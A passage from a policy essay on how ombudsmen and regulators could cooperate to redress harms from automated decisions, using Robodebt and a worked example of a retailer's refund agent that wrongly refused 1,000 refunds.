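Keeping the two tasks apart also leaves the harmed person to work out which institution can help. A Robodebt recipient could turn to at least four institutions, each of which could do something different.

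| Body | What it could do for one recipient | What it could do about the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Cancel her debt | Nothing binding |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Investigate her complaint and recommend a remedy | Investigate and recommend changes |
| Information Commissioner | Look into a complaint about her privacy | Examine how agencies matched her tax and welfare data |
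| Federal Court | Rule that her debt was unlawful | Settle the legal question for everyone |

Someone who wanted to clear her debt would obviously choose the tribunal, but the Federal Court was the best place to stop the scheme. Few people who are short of money will choose the slower, more expensive option to help strangers.

She also has to know that software was involved. A later review by the Information Commissioner's office found that Australian agencies still published little about their automated decisions. Four agencies acknowledged using such systems, and outside evidence suggested that two more did, but the reviewers rated no agency's disclosure as "better practice", according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

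*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and inadequate redress. It asks the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together. If these two gaps were filled separately, an incident report could still fail to reach both the affected customer and the body handling her complaint.

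### From 30 complaints to 1,000 refunds

Institutions can stay separate and still pass each other what they need. Suppose an ombudsman handles complaints about the retailer's refund agent, a regulator supervises the agent, and all 1,000 wrong refusals in a month come from the extended returns period. The two bodies could work together like this:

1. Every refusal notice carries a reference number that identifies the entry in the agent's log. A customer who disagrees enters the number in one online form, without having to choose between the ombudsman and the regulator.
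2. The ombudsman decides her case and gets her $80 back. She doesn't have to wait for anyone to investigate the agent.
3. The regulator receives the same complaint without her name, along with the ombudsman's finding on what went wrong. When the ombudsman upholds a third complaint with the same cause within a month, the regulator opens an inquiry and the retailer has to stop deleting logs.
4. The regulator orders the retailer to search its logs for customers who returned a purchase after the ordinary deadline but before the extended one, and whom the agent refused. The search finds 1,200 refusals.
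5. Staff check all 1,200 and find that 200 were correct for other reasons, such as damage to the goods.
6. The retailer has already paid the 30 customers who complained. It refunds the other 970 to the cards they used, at a cost of $77,600, and tells them why.
7. The regulator checks a sample of new decisions before it closes the inquiry.

A threshold of three complaints would work quickly and cause few false alarms. With 30 complaints a month, the third would arrive after about three days. A better agent might make only scattered mistakes that led to five upheld complaints a month. If each complaint could have any of 20 equally likely causes, three would share a cause by chance in only about one month in 40.

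Step 5 costs little. Checking 1,200 refusals at two minutes each takes 40 hours, which costs $1,200 in wages at $30 an hour. It saves the retailer $16,000 in refunds it doesn't owe. If each customer's loss were only $5, paying all 1,200 without checking would be cheaper.

The retailer should also pay people automatically, not just invite them to claim. If it emailed the 970 customers and half replied, it would still keep $38,800 that it owed. The Australian government could repay hundreds of thousands of Robodebt victims because it had a record of every debt it had collected, and the retailer has a similar record of its refusals.

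None of this depends on the retailer being candid, because the complaints come from its customers. But the retailer might do what the Department of Human Services did, and pay each complainant while rejecting the reasoning behind the decisions. It would help to give the retailer 30 days, once the regulator has confirmed the fault, to either apply the finding to everyone affected or challenge it publicly in court. Under such a rule, the department could not have kept losing cases in private.

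### Limits on sharing

Robodebt is also a warning about sharing logs, because it began when one agency used another's records for a purpose they didn't suit. The refund search also uses records to infer who owes what, but a mistake costs the retailer $80, whereas Robodebt's mistakes fell on people who had to disprove them. A search of the logs may also reveal customers the agent paid by mistake. If the retailer could use the search to demand that money back, customers would have reason to fear complaining, so the regulator should allow the search only for paying people.

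The customer needs access to the record's entry for her own request and to the rule the agent applied, the ombudsman needs the entries for the cases it decides, and the regulator needs every entry. The retailer's confidential analysis of why its agent failed could stay with the regulator. This would preserve some of the candour that protected reporting is meant to encourage.

Regulators also have to inform the people harmed, because some faults never lead to a complaint. A company or regulator could be required to notify an identifiable person once it has good reason to believe that an agent harmed them. This duty could come with a short deadline and a named contact instead of a public inbox. The company could keep the first notice brief and say what it doesn't yet know.

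Australia is considering something similar for data breaches. Services Australia may get the power to make outside organisations quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The Australian National Audit Office has also recommended that regulators share what they learn about breaches at third parties. Both measures concern personal data, so they wouldn't cover an agent that wrongly refused a refund or cancelled a stranger's trip.

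Repaying a whole group is straightforward for refunds because the log records who lost money and how much. It is much harder for the biased hiring agent because nobody can tell which 200 of the 4,100 rejected women should have passed. The employer could notify all 4,100 and offer to reconsider their applications, or divide compensation for 200 lost chances among them. Either remedy would give most of the women something they might not have been owed and give the 200 less than they lost.
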